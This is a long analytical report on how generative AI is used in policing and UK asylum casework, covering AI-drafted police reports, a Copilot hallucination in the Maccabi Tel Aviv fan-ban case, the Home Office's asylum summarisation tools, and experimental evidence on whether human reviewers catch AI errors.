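In a hypothetical traffic stop, an officer asks a driver whether he has had a few drinks. The driver is hunting for his insurance card and mutters "yeah, yeah" to show he is listening. The AI-drafted report says he admitted drinking. The officer thought she smelled alcohol, so the sentence looks right to her and she signs the report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has raised the same worry about how the software interprets "yeah".

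A prosecutor may read an AI-drafted police report when deciding whether to charge someone, and a defence lawyer may read it when advising a client whether to plead guilty. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so there is a fair chance that nobody will ever check the report against the body-camera recording. The ACLU's paper on Draft One, an AI tool for writing police reports, notes that these reports are often the only official account of an incident. In a paper reviewed in the online law journal Jotwell, the law professor Andrew Ferguson warns that AI drafts could lead to a "digital poisoning" of fact-finding. A police report identifies the victim and the perpetrator, affects which defences are available, and gives lawyers material for challenging witnesses at trial.

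The last of these uses is especially vulnerable because the draft may also alter the officer's memory, as the ACLU paper warned. A lawyer would normally check the officer's testimony against what she wrote at the time, but the two will match if the draft shaped both. Psychologists have long known that misleading information received after an event can change what witnesses remember. It is still unclear how strongly this affects an officer who edits a draft soon after the incident, but an experiment with real officers could answer the question.

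Draft One gives dishonest officers a new excuse, because they can easily blame the software for a false sentence when nobody has kept the draft. Officers also make mistakes, and sometimes lie, in reports they write themselves, and a determined lawyer can still check the recording.

### Whether the reports are faster or more accurate

Vendors including Axon and Truleo have claimed that AI can cut the time spent on police reports by 80% to 90%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Axon's advertising quoted police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who put their time savings at 82%. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Ian Adams, a criminologist and former officer, expected some time savings but thought the 82% figure was flimsy because it came from officers' own estimates.

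In *No man's hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in the patrol division of the police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, where Barter was a lieutenant. In a preregistered trial covering 85 officers and 755 reports, they randomly assigned officers to write with or without Draft One and found no significant difference in how long the reports took. An analysis of a full year's 6,084 reports gave the same result. The trial could have missed a saving of a minute or two, but it would have detected a cut of 82%.

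The result comes from one department and an early version of the product, so a newer version might do better elsewhere. Officers may also be poor judges of the time they save. In a survey after a randomised trial in a single agency, 48% of the patrol officers given the AI tool said it saved them time, but their views of its speed did not differ significantly from those of officers without it.

In a later experiment, researchers gave 92 police supervisors a set of 80 reports, 20 of which officers had written with Draft One. The supervisors averaged almost 22 years' experience of approving reports, but they identified the AI-assisted ones no better than chance, according to the ACLU. The AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read. The supervisors rated them lower for accuracy but approved them at the same rate as the others.

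The accuracy finding is suggestive but not conclusive. Its p-value was 0.038, so a gap at least that large would appear in about one in 26 experiments if AI made no difference. But the researchers compared six ratings, and with six independent comparisons the chance of at least one p-value that low by luck is about one in five. The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six, which strengthens the case a little, but the same people gave all the ratings, so these are not six separate pieces of evidence. Counting errors against the video would test accuracy more directly.

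### ChatGPT and use-of-force reports in Chicago

Draft One at least starts from a recording of the incident. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, described body-camera video of an immigration agent typing a brief sentence into ChatGPT and asking it to turn that into a narrative for a use-of-force report, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). A chatbot given so little information can produce a full report only by padding or inventing.

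Ellis put this in a footnote to a 223-page opinion on how agents had treated protesters during an immigration crackdown. She had found several reports that did not match the footage. In one incident, agents reported that a cyclist had thrown a bicycle at them. The video showed that agents had thrown tear gas, then taken a protester's bicycle and thrown it, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Federal agents engaged in widespread misrepresentations to justify use of force*.

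Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports", but she did not find that it had caused any particular error. The footnote therefore mainly affected whether a court would believe the agents. Most of her criticism was of the agents themselves, and agents who want to justify using force have a reason to misdescribe it with or without a chatbot. The day before she released the opinion, an appeals court had temporarily halted her order restricting their use of force because it considered the order too broad (Fox 32 Chicago's *Judge's 200-page report reveals new details on federal immigration crackdown in Chicago* reports the sequence).

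### The football match that never took place

The most consequential known AI fabrication in British policing involved a football match. Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club, were due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police advised the city's Safety Advisory Group, which includes the council and the police, that Maccabi's supporters should not attend. The group agreed on 16 October. After an outcry, it asked the police for a written report and met again on 24 October to reconsider.

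In that report, the police described a match between Maccabi and West Ham United in London on 9 November 2023, but there had been no such match. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the force's evidence for the home secretary. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reported that a member of the force had traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

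The invented match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed, and several of the others made Maccabi's fans look more dangerous than the evidence justified. The police described fans throwing "innocent members of the public into the river" before a match in Amsterdam in 2024. Dutch police told Cooke that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, but the Dutch commanders said the number was 1,200. The chief constable later told MPs that the 5,000 figure was a "professional assumption", so a person rather than an AI tool seems to have made at least one of the errors.

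It is unclear whether Copilot caused the ban. The invented match first appeared in writing a week after the group had decided to exclude the fans, and the police had not mentioned it in their earlier briefings. But according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, some questionable claims about Amsterdam in a police letter of 10 October also came from an AI search. The police sent that letter to the group's chair before the decision. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, meaning that officers had already formed a view of the fans and read new information as support for it. Such officers were unlikely to question a search result that supported their view.

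Ordinary checks, such as looking up West Ham's fixtures, might still have caught the errors. But some of the material had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report. An officer had also thrown away his handwritten notes of the meeting with the Dutch police, so Cooke could not establish exactly what they had said.

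The force's leaders then made things worse by giving MPs incorrect explanations. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in December that the West Ham claim came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the claim came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct himself. The committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it, since staff had used Copilot without authorisation and had not told him at first. But others in the force knew about the use of Copilot by 6 January, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

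Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, said on 14 January that she had no confidence in Guildford. No home secretary had done this to a police leader for two decades, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026). Jacques (2026) reported in *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations* that Guildford had retired by 16 January, blaming a "political and media frenzy".

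The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, is still investigating. In August the IOPC (2026) said it was treating the conduct of Guildford, of a senior officer and of a member of staff as possible gross misconduct, and that of two other officers as possible misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

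### Two investigations in Derbyshire

The West Midlands errors went into safety advice, but AI may also have affected criminal evidence in another force. In June 2026 Derbyshire Constabulary announced a criminal investigation into whether one of its officers had used AI to create "evidential material in a number of cases". The suspected offence is perverting the course of justice, which can carry a long prison sentence. The force took the officer off frontline duties and was working with the Crown Prosecution Service on the cases affected, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026). It had made no arrests and did not say what the material was, so it is not publicly known whether the allegation concerns invented evidence or real evidence rewritten by AI. No charge appears to have followed so far.

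A second case in the same force, apparently about a different officer, concerns the alleged misuse of approved software. Derbyshire had allowed officers to use Copilot since May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports, on condition that they did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. The IOPC is investigating a senior detective for allegedly entering such data and using Copilot to make and justify decisions in criminal investigations, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). The alleged conduct dates back to the month Copilot was approved, and the force referred the detective to the IOPC in June 2026 after an internal review. If the allegation is true, the condition did not stop the detective, though the review eventually found the problem.

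### Refusals by prosecutors and police leaders

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, will not accept AI-assisted police narratives. In Santa Clara County, California, the district attorney asked police to disclose in each report any use of Draft One, Axon's AI tool, but one local department started using it before Axon had finished the disclosure feature. In Britain, Alex Murray, who leads national police work on AI, said in June 2026 that he had told several forces to stop drafting court statements with AI because it was unreliable. Police Professional reported that he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse.

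A ban like King County's is simple and puts the burden on the police, who chose the tool, but it is hard to enforce. If supervisors with two decades' experience cannot tell which reports involved AI, prosecutors probably cannot either, so the ban depends on officers admitting they used it.

### Disclosure laws in Utah and California

Both states passed laws on AI use in police reports in 2025. In Utah, reports written wholly or partly with generative AI must include a disclaimer, and officers must certify that they have checked the reports for accuracy. California's law, SB 524, took effect in January 2026 and goes further. Departments must disclose the use of AI, keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, and log who used the tool and which recording it worked from.

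A disclosure line makes AI-assisted police reports easier to find, as EFF learned when it requested them from departments. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which puts a disclosure at the bottom of each such report, searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, whom Axon has promoted as a customer, said they had no way to produce a list. Axon could have produced one, because it tracks internally which reports use the tool, and it exported that data for a Colorado department that was struggling with a similar request.

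California's rule on keeping drafts matters more for a defendant, because only the first draft shows what the officer accepted, changed or failed to notice. While the bill was before the legislature, EFF pointed out that Axon's Draft One could not comply because it deleted the drafts. Axon would have had to change the product to keep selling it lawfully in California.

Neither Utah nor California appears to have published figures on compliance with its law. Utah's law was already in force when the Heber City software wrote a frog into a draft police report. Someone corrected that draft, but the error was easy to spot. A better test would be for defence lawyers in California to request the first draft in a sample of cases. The share of departments able to produce it would show whether the law there is working.

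Officers who use a chatbot on their own phones are harder to oversee. California's law still applies to the reports they write, but the department has no draft to keep unless the officer saves one. Handlogten (2026, *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*) searched in November for American guidance on unapproved AI use in policing and found no statewide rule. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, updated in June 2026, mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage about detecting malware. The state laws also don't cover federal immigration agents, including the one Ellis saw using ChatGPT.

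## AI summaries in asylum and immigration decisions

Asylum caseworkers in Britain have a better record to work from than many social workers, because a transcript of the claimant's interview stays on file and the claimant may correct it. Since April 2026, however, the Home Office has given every caseworker a tool that summarises the transcript, and claimants do not see the summary.

The tool is called Asylum Case Summarisation. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about claimants' home countries and was extended to all caseworkers in July 2025. The Home Office has said publicly only that the tools use a large language model. Open Rights Group identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and the department accesses through Microsoft's cloud. Newer models might summarise better, but caseworkers are not using them for this.

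### One claim, from interview to decision

To decide whether a claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution, a caseworker needs both the claimant's own account and information about the country. Each tool handles one of these.

Suppose a claimant, Leila, says that a militia threatened her because her brother deserted. Before the interview, her caseworker can ask Asylum Policy Search whether the militia is active in her region. The tool searches the Home Office's country notes, which already condense reports by other governments, charities and journalists, and writes a short answer. Caseworkers are supposed to open the full note as well.

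Leila then tells her story through an interpreter. The interview record may be incomplete before any AI summarises it. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, the borders inspector, Tuckett (2026), found that some caseworkers had asked applicants to limit their answers and that some interviews had not explored important facts. Most caseworkers he surveyed in summer 2025 said that two hours was too short for a thorough interview. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 it had allowed at least two and a half hours.

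Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. On page 8 of Leila's, she says the militia came to her house in March. On page 34, she adds that they came back in June with a photograph of her brother. When the caseworker returns to the file, Asylum Case Summarisation reduces the transcript to a brief account of her claim, which might mention only the March visit.

The caseworker uses the policy tool again while writing the decision. Leila's lawyer has sent in a statement about the June visit, and to someone who has read only the summary, Leila seems to have added a second visit later to strengthen a weak claim. Refusals often depend on whether officials believe the claimant, so this one omission could badly damage her case. Page 34 would clear this up, but the caseworker may not read that far.

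Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that the risk of misinterpretation grows when a model summarises interviews with people whose first language is not English.

### What the pilots tested

The Home Office tried both tools in 2024 and published its findings in April 2025 in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*. It tested each tool in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. In the first round, 60 caseworkers used the summary tool for eight weeks while 15 worked without it, and the second round had 45 caseworkers with the tool and 15 without. Across both rounds, caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. In the policy tool's pilot, 50 users logged 270 cases and a comparison group of 30 logged 214.

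The time savings that ministers quote come from these pilots. The 37 minutes saved on policy search is the sum of about 12 minutes saved before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Caseworkers logged all of the times themselves. The department did not explain how it decided who received the tools, so the quicker workers may have ended up in one group.

In the pilot, technical specialists, whose usual job includes checking the quality of colleagues' work, read every summary before a caseworker saw it. They withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. Specialists now check only a small sample, so most summaries reach caseworkers without this check.

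That weakens the department's most reassuring finding, that the summary tool made decisions neither better nor worse. It would apply to the present service only if someone were still removing the bad summaries. The test was also weak. Reviewers scored a sample of decisions from each group, and a similar share passed, but the department did not publish the sample size. If they had checked 50 decisions from each group (a hypothetical figure), a gap of nearly 20 percentage points could have arisen by chance, and a real difference of that size could have gone undetected.

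The scoring also has problems. Tuckett reports that senior caseworkers who checked the technical specialists' work on decisions rated only 38% of it satisfactory in the year to October 2025.

Campaigners often cite the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered that survey, so the figure represents about six caseworkers. About three-quarters of the 26 said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, and 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. A second survey received six replies, and the department discarded it. In the survey on the policy tool, about two of the 39 respondents lacked confidence in its accuracy, and just over half wanted to keep using it.

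Some caseworkers in the pilot saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. Without them, checking one sentence can require searching fifty pages, and a caseworker with a target to meet has a strong incentive to skip the check. The Home Office recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout and carrying out a full evaluation afterwards.

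### What the live checks found

The best evidence on the summary tool since its rollout comes from Open Rights Group, which spent six months obtaining it. Labour MP Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Green MP Carla Denyer helped by putting written questions to ministers.

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Of these, 139 passed and 45 failed, according to the department's replies to freedom of information requests, quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). The other 19 are unexplained. The first reviewer had probably flagged some of them without failing them, since flagged summaries also go to a second review. The second reviewers looked at 56 summaries and failed 30.

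The first-stage failure rate is therefore 22% (45 of 203). If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28%. Counting only the 30 that failed the second review gives 15%, with a range of roughly 11% to 20%. The lower rate is probably fairer if the second review is meant to correct the first. But the two sets of reviewers evidently disagreed about many summaries, so the standard for a pass is not very firm.

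These ranges account only for random sampling error, and it is not publicly known how the specialists chose the summaries. If they started with summaries that caseworkers had complained about, 22% is too high for the service as a whole. If they avoided the longest transcripts, it could be too low. Multiplying 22% by the number of cases would therefore not give a reliable total of faulty summaries.

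The tool has also not necessarily become less accurate since the pilot, though Open Rights Group stresses that the new rates are higher than the old 9%. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had information missing. The live checks use a form with five criteria, and a summary fails if it is not useful for getting oriented in the case or if it scores 2 or below for consistency with the interview. An accurate but unhelpful summary might therefore fail now but have passed in the 2024 pilot.

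The change of standard could also leave errors uncounted, which is more worrying. Another of the five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth points out that a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. The summary of Leila's interview might well pass, because everything in it is true and it gives a caseworker a quick idea of her claim. The published failure rates could therefore exclude the kind of error that harms her.

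Open Rights Group also says that specialists checked just 0.3% of summaries, but this figure is uncertain. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* explains that it comes from dividing the 203 summaries checked by an estimated 70,000 cases that the department processed in those four months, and that the number of summaries is not public. The 70,000 looks too high. According to Tuckett, fewer than 50,000 people were waiting for a first decision by November 2025, so some cases may well have been counted in more than one month. If the tool produced 20,000 summaries, the specialists checked about 1%.

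Either share would be smaller than the 2% of decisions and 2% of interviews that the Home Office samples for its routine quality checks. The share hardly matters for estimating an error rate, since 203 summaries chosen at random would be a reasonable sample of 20,000 or 70,000. It matters a great deal for protecting claimants, because at least 98% of summaries reached caseworkers without a specialist reviewing them, whichever total is used.

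The other safeguards add little. The monthly quality check covers whether a caseworker considered all the documents in a claim, but not whether the summary was accurate. Caseworkers can report bad summaries by email, but sent only seven reports in four months. If the tool had produced only 5,000 summaries and 15% were unfit for use, caseworkers would have received 750 unfit summaries and failed to notice or report most of them.

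The policy tool has even less supervision. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it with the department's country policy team. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this had stopped. The Home Office logs every question caseworkers ask the tool, so it could still audit the answers.

Open Rights Group also doubts that the tools have sped anything up. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the group found that the average number of initial decisions a month has fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period a year earlier, and that the average wait between interview and decision has grown by 29%. Many other factors affect these figures, including a shorter queue and the loss of experienced staff, so they are poor evidence that the summary tool slows caseworkers down. But they make it hard for ministers to cite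 a faster service as proof that the tool works.

### What the Home Office has not published

Neither tool appears on the UK's public register of algorithms, although the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have registered their own summarising tools. The Home Office's only entry is about visitor visas. It told campaigners that it began developing the asylum tools before registration became compulsory, and that the records "are being completed retrospectively". By then, Policy Search had been in use across the country for more than a year.

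The Home Office has released only redacted versions of its data protection assessments. It said its equality impact assessments showed that the tools complied with its legal duties. The department refused the campaign group Foxglove's request for the equality assessment of the summary tool, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. It has also withheld the prompt, the standing instruction to the model on what a summary should contain.

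The prompt is probably the most useful of the missing documents. It would show, for example, whether the department tells the model to keep dates, to note when a claimant corrected herself, or to stay within a certain length. An expert in asylum law could spot a dangerous instruction in a few minutes. A government may reasonably withhold details that would help people cheat, but claimants do not write to the summariser, and knowing its instructions seems unlikely to help an invented story succeed.

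Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* describes a study for Open Rights Group that covers other Home Office projects, including ones to estimate asylum seekers' ages and flag suspected sham marriages. The department often gave limited replies to requests for information because of national security exemptions.

### The argument that the tools are unlawful

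In March 2026, lawyers commissioned by Open Rights Group set out the case against the tools in a joint opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). They start from the caseworker's legal duty to examine all the material facts. They argue that both tools write new text, which comes between the caseworker and the evidence and may leave out something crucial.

The lawyers then ask what would stop that from leading to a wrong decision. They found no way to trace a summary back to the transcript, no chance for the claimant to correct it, and no clear guidance or auditing to ensure that caseworkers read the originals. The policy tool's pilot had measured only whether users felt confident, not how often the tool's answers were right. The department had also published nothing to show that it had considered doing the job without generative AI. For instance, a search tool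 that returned passages with page numbers would save some reading time and could not make up text.

Several legal risks follow from this, according to the lawyers.

1. Many claimants say they face torture or inhuman treatment, which Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids. A state must assess such claims rigorously, and relying on summaries that may be wrong, without proper safeguards, is unlikely to be rigorous enough.
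2. Public bodies must take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before they act, a rule that lawyers call the Tameside duty after a case from the 1970s. Here it would oblige the Home Office to measure the tools' accuracy, their bias and their effect on decisions.
3. A caseworker who relies on a summary that omitted relevant evidence has failed to consider that evidence, and a decision that rests on a material error of fact can be unlawful too.
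4. Fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants that it uses AI, explain how, and give them the summaries.
5. Data protection law requires accurate personal data and a chance to correct it, and the Home Office has not published enough to show that it has met its equality duty.

Answering for the Home Office, Norris told MPs that officials make the decisions and must read all the evidence first. He said the department had never given claimants details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this.

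That answers the first and third arguments well, provided that caseworkers do read everything. A summary that leaves out the June visit does not harm Leila if the official has also read page 34. The faster reading times in the trial leave it uncertain whether caseworkers read everything, but an instruction to do so at least fills one of the gaps the lawyers complained of in March.

It does not answer the fairness argument, which holds even if every caseworker is diligent. The Home Office's strongest point is Norris's comparison with other office tools, since nobody expects officials to tell claimants which search engine or template they used. The lawyers would say that a search engine does not write a new account of what a claimant said. The lawyers' case seems stronger for summaries, because the department already lets claimants correct the transcript and the summary is a second, less reliable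 version of the same interview. It is weaker for the policy tool, which draws on notes that lawyers can read.

One side commissioned the opinion, and no court appears to have ruled on the argument. Open Rights Group, quoted by EIN, says the opinion "opens the way to legal challenges" by applicants who believe the Home Office used AI in their cases. Since April, the Home Office has used AI in almost all new claims, but most of these applicants do not know it.

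### The borders inspector

John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, could test many of these claims, and both the lawyers and Open Rights Group want him to. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a WIRED story, a British watchdog may investigate the tools. No one has independently inspected them so far, and the Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage.

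Tuckett's last report on asylum casework has one paragraph on AI. He sent the report to the home secretary in March 2026, before the summary tool's rollout, using evidence his inspectors had gathered in the second half of 2025. They found that the policy tool varied in effectiveness and reliability. Managers said many staff did not know about it because its launch had clashed with that of Microsoft Copilot, which caseworkers may not use for interviews or decisions. Inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT improperly in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with those cases.

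In an official survey of caseworkers that summer, 95 of the 252 who answered the question had used the policy tool and 38 had used some AI tool other than the two official ones. The published results do not name those other tools or show how many of the 38 broke the rules. Caseworkers' views of AI were mildly favourable. Among the 138 for whom the question applied, 72 agreed that the tools gave accurate and relevant information and 21 disagreed. Fifty-five agreed that AI had made them more productive and 38 did not.

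The rest of the report is more relevant to the tools than that paragraph. Tuckett found that managers had prioritised the number of decisions over their quality for years, and 84% of the caseworkers surveyed thought senior managers cared most about quantity. More than 40% of caseworkers had left in a year, typically after about 11 months in the job. He calculated that only 54% of decisions met the department's quality standard in the year to October 2025, against a target of 75%, though the Home Office put the figure at 62%.

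Supporters of the tools could also cite these findings. Many decisions are already poor, and a summary that brings out the main points of a claim may well help a new and hurried caseworker. But the Home Office's whole defence depends on caseworkers reading long transcripts carefully, and Tuckett describes a workplace that gives them little time or reason to do so.

### Appeals

A refused claimant can usually appeal, and a tribunal judge may find what the caseworker missed. Appeals would also be the best source of evidence about the tools. If judges overturned refusals more often after April 2026, and especially if they kept finding facts in the transcript that were missing from the decision letter, the summaries would be an obvious possible cause.

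The Home Office has been poorly equipped to look for this. Tuckett found that the department had been unable to send decision-making units data on the outcomes of appeals against their decisions since it changed its casework system. The department expected to fix this by the end of 2025. In 2024, a small unit that reviews some cases before they reach a tribunal withdrew a number of refusals, 74% of them because the decision was wrong or partly flawed. This figure predates the rollout of both tools, so it could serve as a baseline.

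AI is also entering the appeal stage. Immigration judges have had training on a restricted version of Copilot that can prepare case outlines and summaries but cannot analyse evidence, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The backlog of asylum appeals had nearly doubled in a year, which makes a time-saving tool attractive. The tool can also point out matters that a decision has failed to address. This is a more promising use than summarising, because a judge with the full papers can check a suspected omission in a few minutes, while finding what a summary has left out means reading the whole file. If judges start from a summary, a fact left out of the summary used for the first decision could be missed again on appeal.

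### Other countries

The European Union's AI Act treats AI that assists decisions on asylum claims as high-risk. The binding duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments has delayed them until December 2027, giving member states 16 more months to introduce asylum tools without them. Johari (2026) notes that only months before the delay, the European Commission had announced a forum on AI in migration to speed up the technology's use. The Act would not bind the Home Office, because Britain is outside the EU.

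Canada's courts have already considered a defence similar to the Home Office's. Canada's immigration department uses Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that shows the details of an application on one screen and helps officers write their reasons for a refusal. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that software had made the decision. The Federal Court rejected this argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer had decided. Chinook is not generative AI, and the judge did not have to consider a tool that rewrites the applicant's own words. But the case suggests that claimants will struggle if they argue that a machine decided, and would do better to challenge what the official read.

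In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security began testing generative AI in 2024. One trial used a language model to help train the officers who interview refugees and asylum seekers, where a mistake would confuse a trainee rather than harm an applicant. Another tested AI summaries of investigators' reports, which is closer to the British use. US Citizenship and Immigration Services is developing a translation system that would be used earlier in the process than either British tool. If it mistranslated a letter from Leila's brother, a caseworker who read the whole English file would still be misled, and only someone who could read the original would notice.

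## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

A caseworker who cannot read a letter in its original language cannot check the translation, however careful she is. Human review fails whenever the reviewer lacks the source, the skill to understand it, the time to read it, or enough authority to overrule the software without getting into trouble for the delay. The error also has to be visible. A reader can catch an invented football match by looking it up, but nothing in a summary shows that it has left out a hospital note.

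The Home Office, Nevada's employment agency and Axon all defend their tools by saying that a person checks the output. None of them has published a figure for how many errors these reviewers catch. Researchers have run controlled tests of similar situations, and the results vary considerably with the task.

### Caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to welfare work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people claim food stamps and other benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. Language models generated the suggestions, but the researchers selected them in advance with help from food stamp experts and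 varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100%.

Unaided caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly, and those with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate answered 76%. But on the questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, unaided caseworkers scored 38% and those who saw a wrong suggestion scored about 19%. On the easiest of these questions, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, so the wrong suggestions led many caseworkers to miss questions they would have got right alone.

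The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought the chatbot was and how accurate it actually was was 0.04, or practically zero. They reported following its suggestions about 70% of the time, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots.

The caseworkers' 76% accuracy is also a problem for supporters of human review, because it is at least 20 points below the accuracy of the chatbots they were using. An agency that cared only about right answers to these questions would have done better to use the chatbots alone. But the researchers had asked participants not to look anything up, so the caseworkers could check the advice only against their own memory. The median time per question was 37 seconds. Officials who check the rules would probably do better.

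### How far experience helps

Researchers first noticed automation bias in aviation, and some of the clearest measurements of it now come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

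The AI was simulated and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures don't predict error rates in real hospitals. The gap between novices and veterans still matters for government, where many reviewers are new. British asylum caseworkers who quit typically do so after about 11 months.

Officials' confidence is a poor guide to how well they catch AI errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, people who trusted the chatbot more did worse when its first answer was wrong, and so did people who said they were familiar with the subject. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical training, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. If that holds in public offices, summaries of very long files will get the least scrutiny.

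### Authority to disagree

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist AI advice that they knew could be discriminatory. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some saw grades from a tool that ignored gender and nationality, and others saw grades from a tool that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which tool they had, and warned that relying on the second tool might lead them to discriminate.

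Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory tool as the fair one. Without advice they slightly favoured women, but with the discriminatory tool they favoured men. They did not follow the advice blindly, since they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time even when the grades differed clearly. The advice shifted the choices of people who thought they were using their own judgement. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's in-house policy design team, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

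In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that nobody told them how their past decisions had turned out. A caseworker whose manager counts decisions is in a similar position.

Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier experiments showing that people rely on AI selectively, when it supports what they already believe. In one, participants judging teachers were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. A later round with Dutch civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find this pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made them more wary.

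### Checking a page of text

Scores and multiple-choice answers are easy to experiment with, but most officials use generative AI for prose. Someone reading a summary tends to form an overall impression, and one bad sentence among eight good ones may not change it. *Averaging Bias* (2026) documents this in four collections of summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to the source. Five AI models checked the same summaries sentence by sentence. In one collection, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had passed as faithful. In the others, the figures were 2%, 7% and 14%. Some of these flags were too strict, but a manual check confirmed that people had passed sentences the source did not support.

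Other evidence is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition mostly gets words wrong, and reviewers can see a wrong word on the page. The paper also warns that omissions are harder to identify.

The best evidence from a government office comes from Colorado. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claimants and their former employers. They tested it in a randomised trial with eight of the state's adjudicators, using real past claims. The adjudicators sent the AI's draft unchanged only 22% of the time. Quality staff, who did not know which version was which, clearly preferred the edited drafts to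 the AI's own.

The eight adjudicators in the trial produced questions of about the same quality with the tool as without it. Trained officials can improve what a model writes, but these eight were fairly experienced, the agency's leaders had picked them, and they had no backlog to clear. The trial also included no planted errors, so it cannot show how many they would have missed.

### Green's argument against relying on review

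Ben Green of the University of Michigan had drawn a harsher conclusion before most of these experiments took place. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and sets out his argument in four steps.

1. Governments have made human oversight a central safeguard against harmful algorithms.
2. It protects people only if overseers can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the policies assume without testing.
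3. The evidence suggests that overseers cannot do this.
4. The rule therefore gives false reassurance. It lets agencies adopt flawed tools they would otherwise struggle to defend, and it moves the blame from agencies and vendors to the front-line official who signed.

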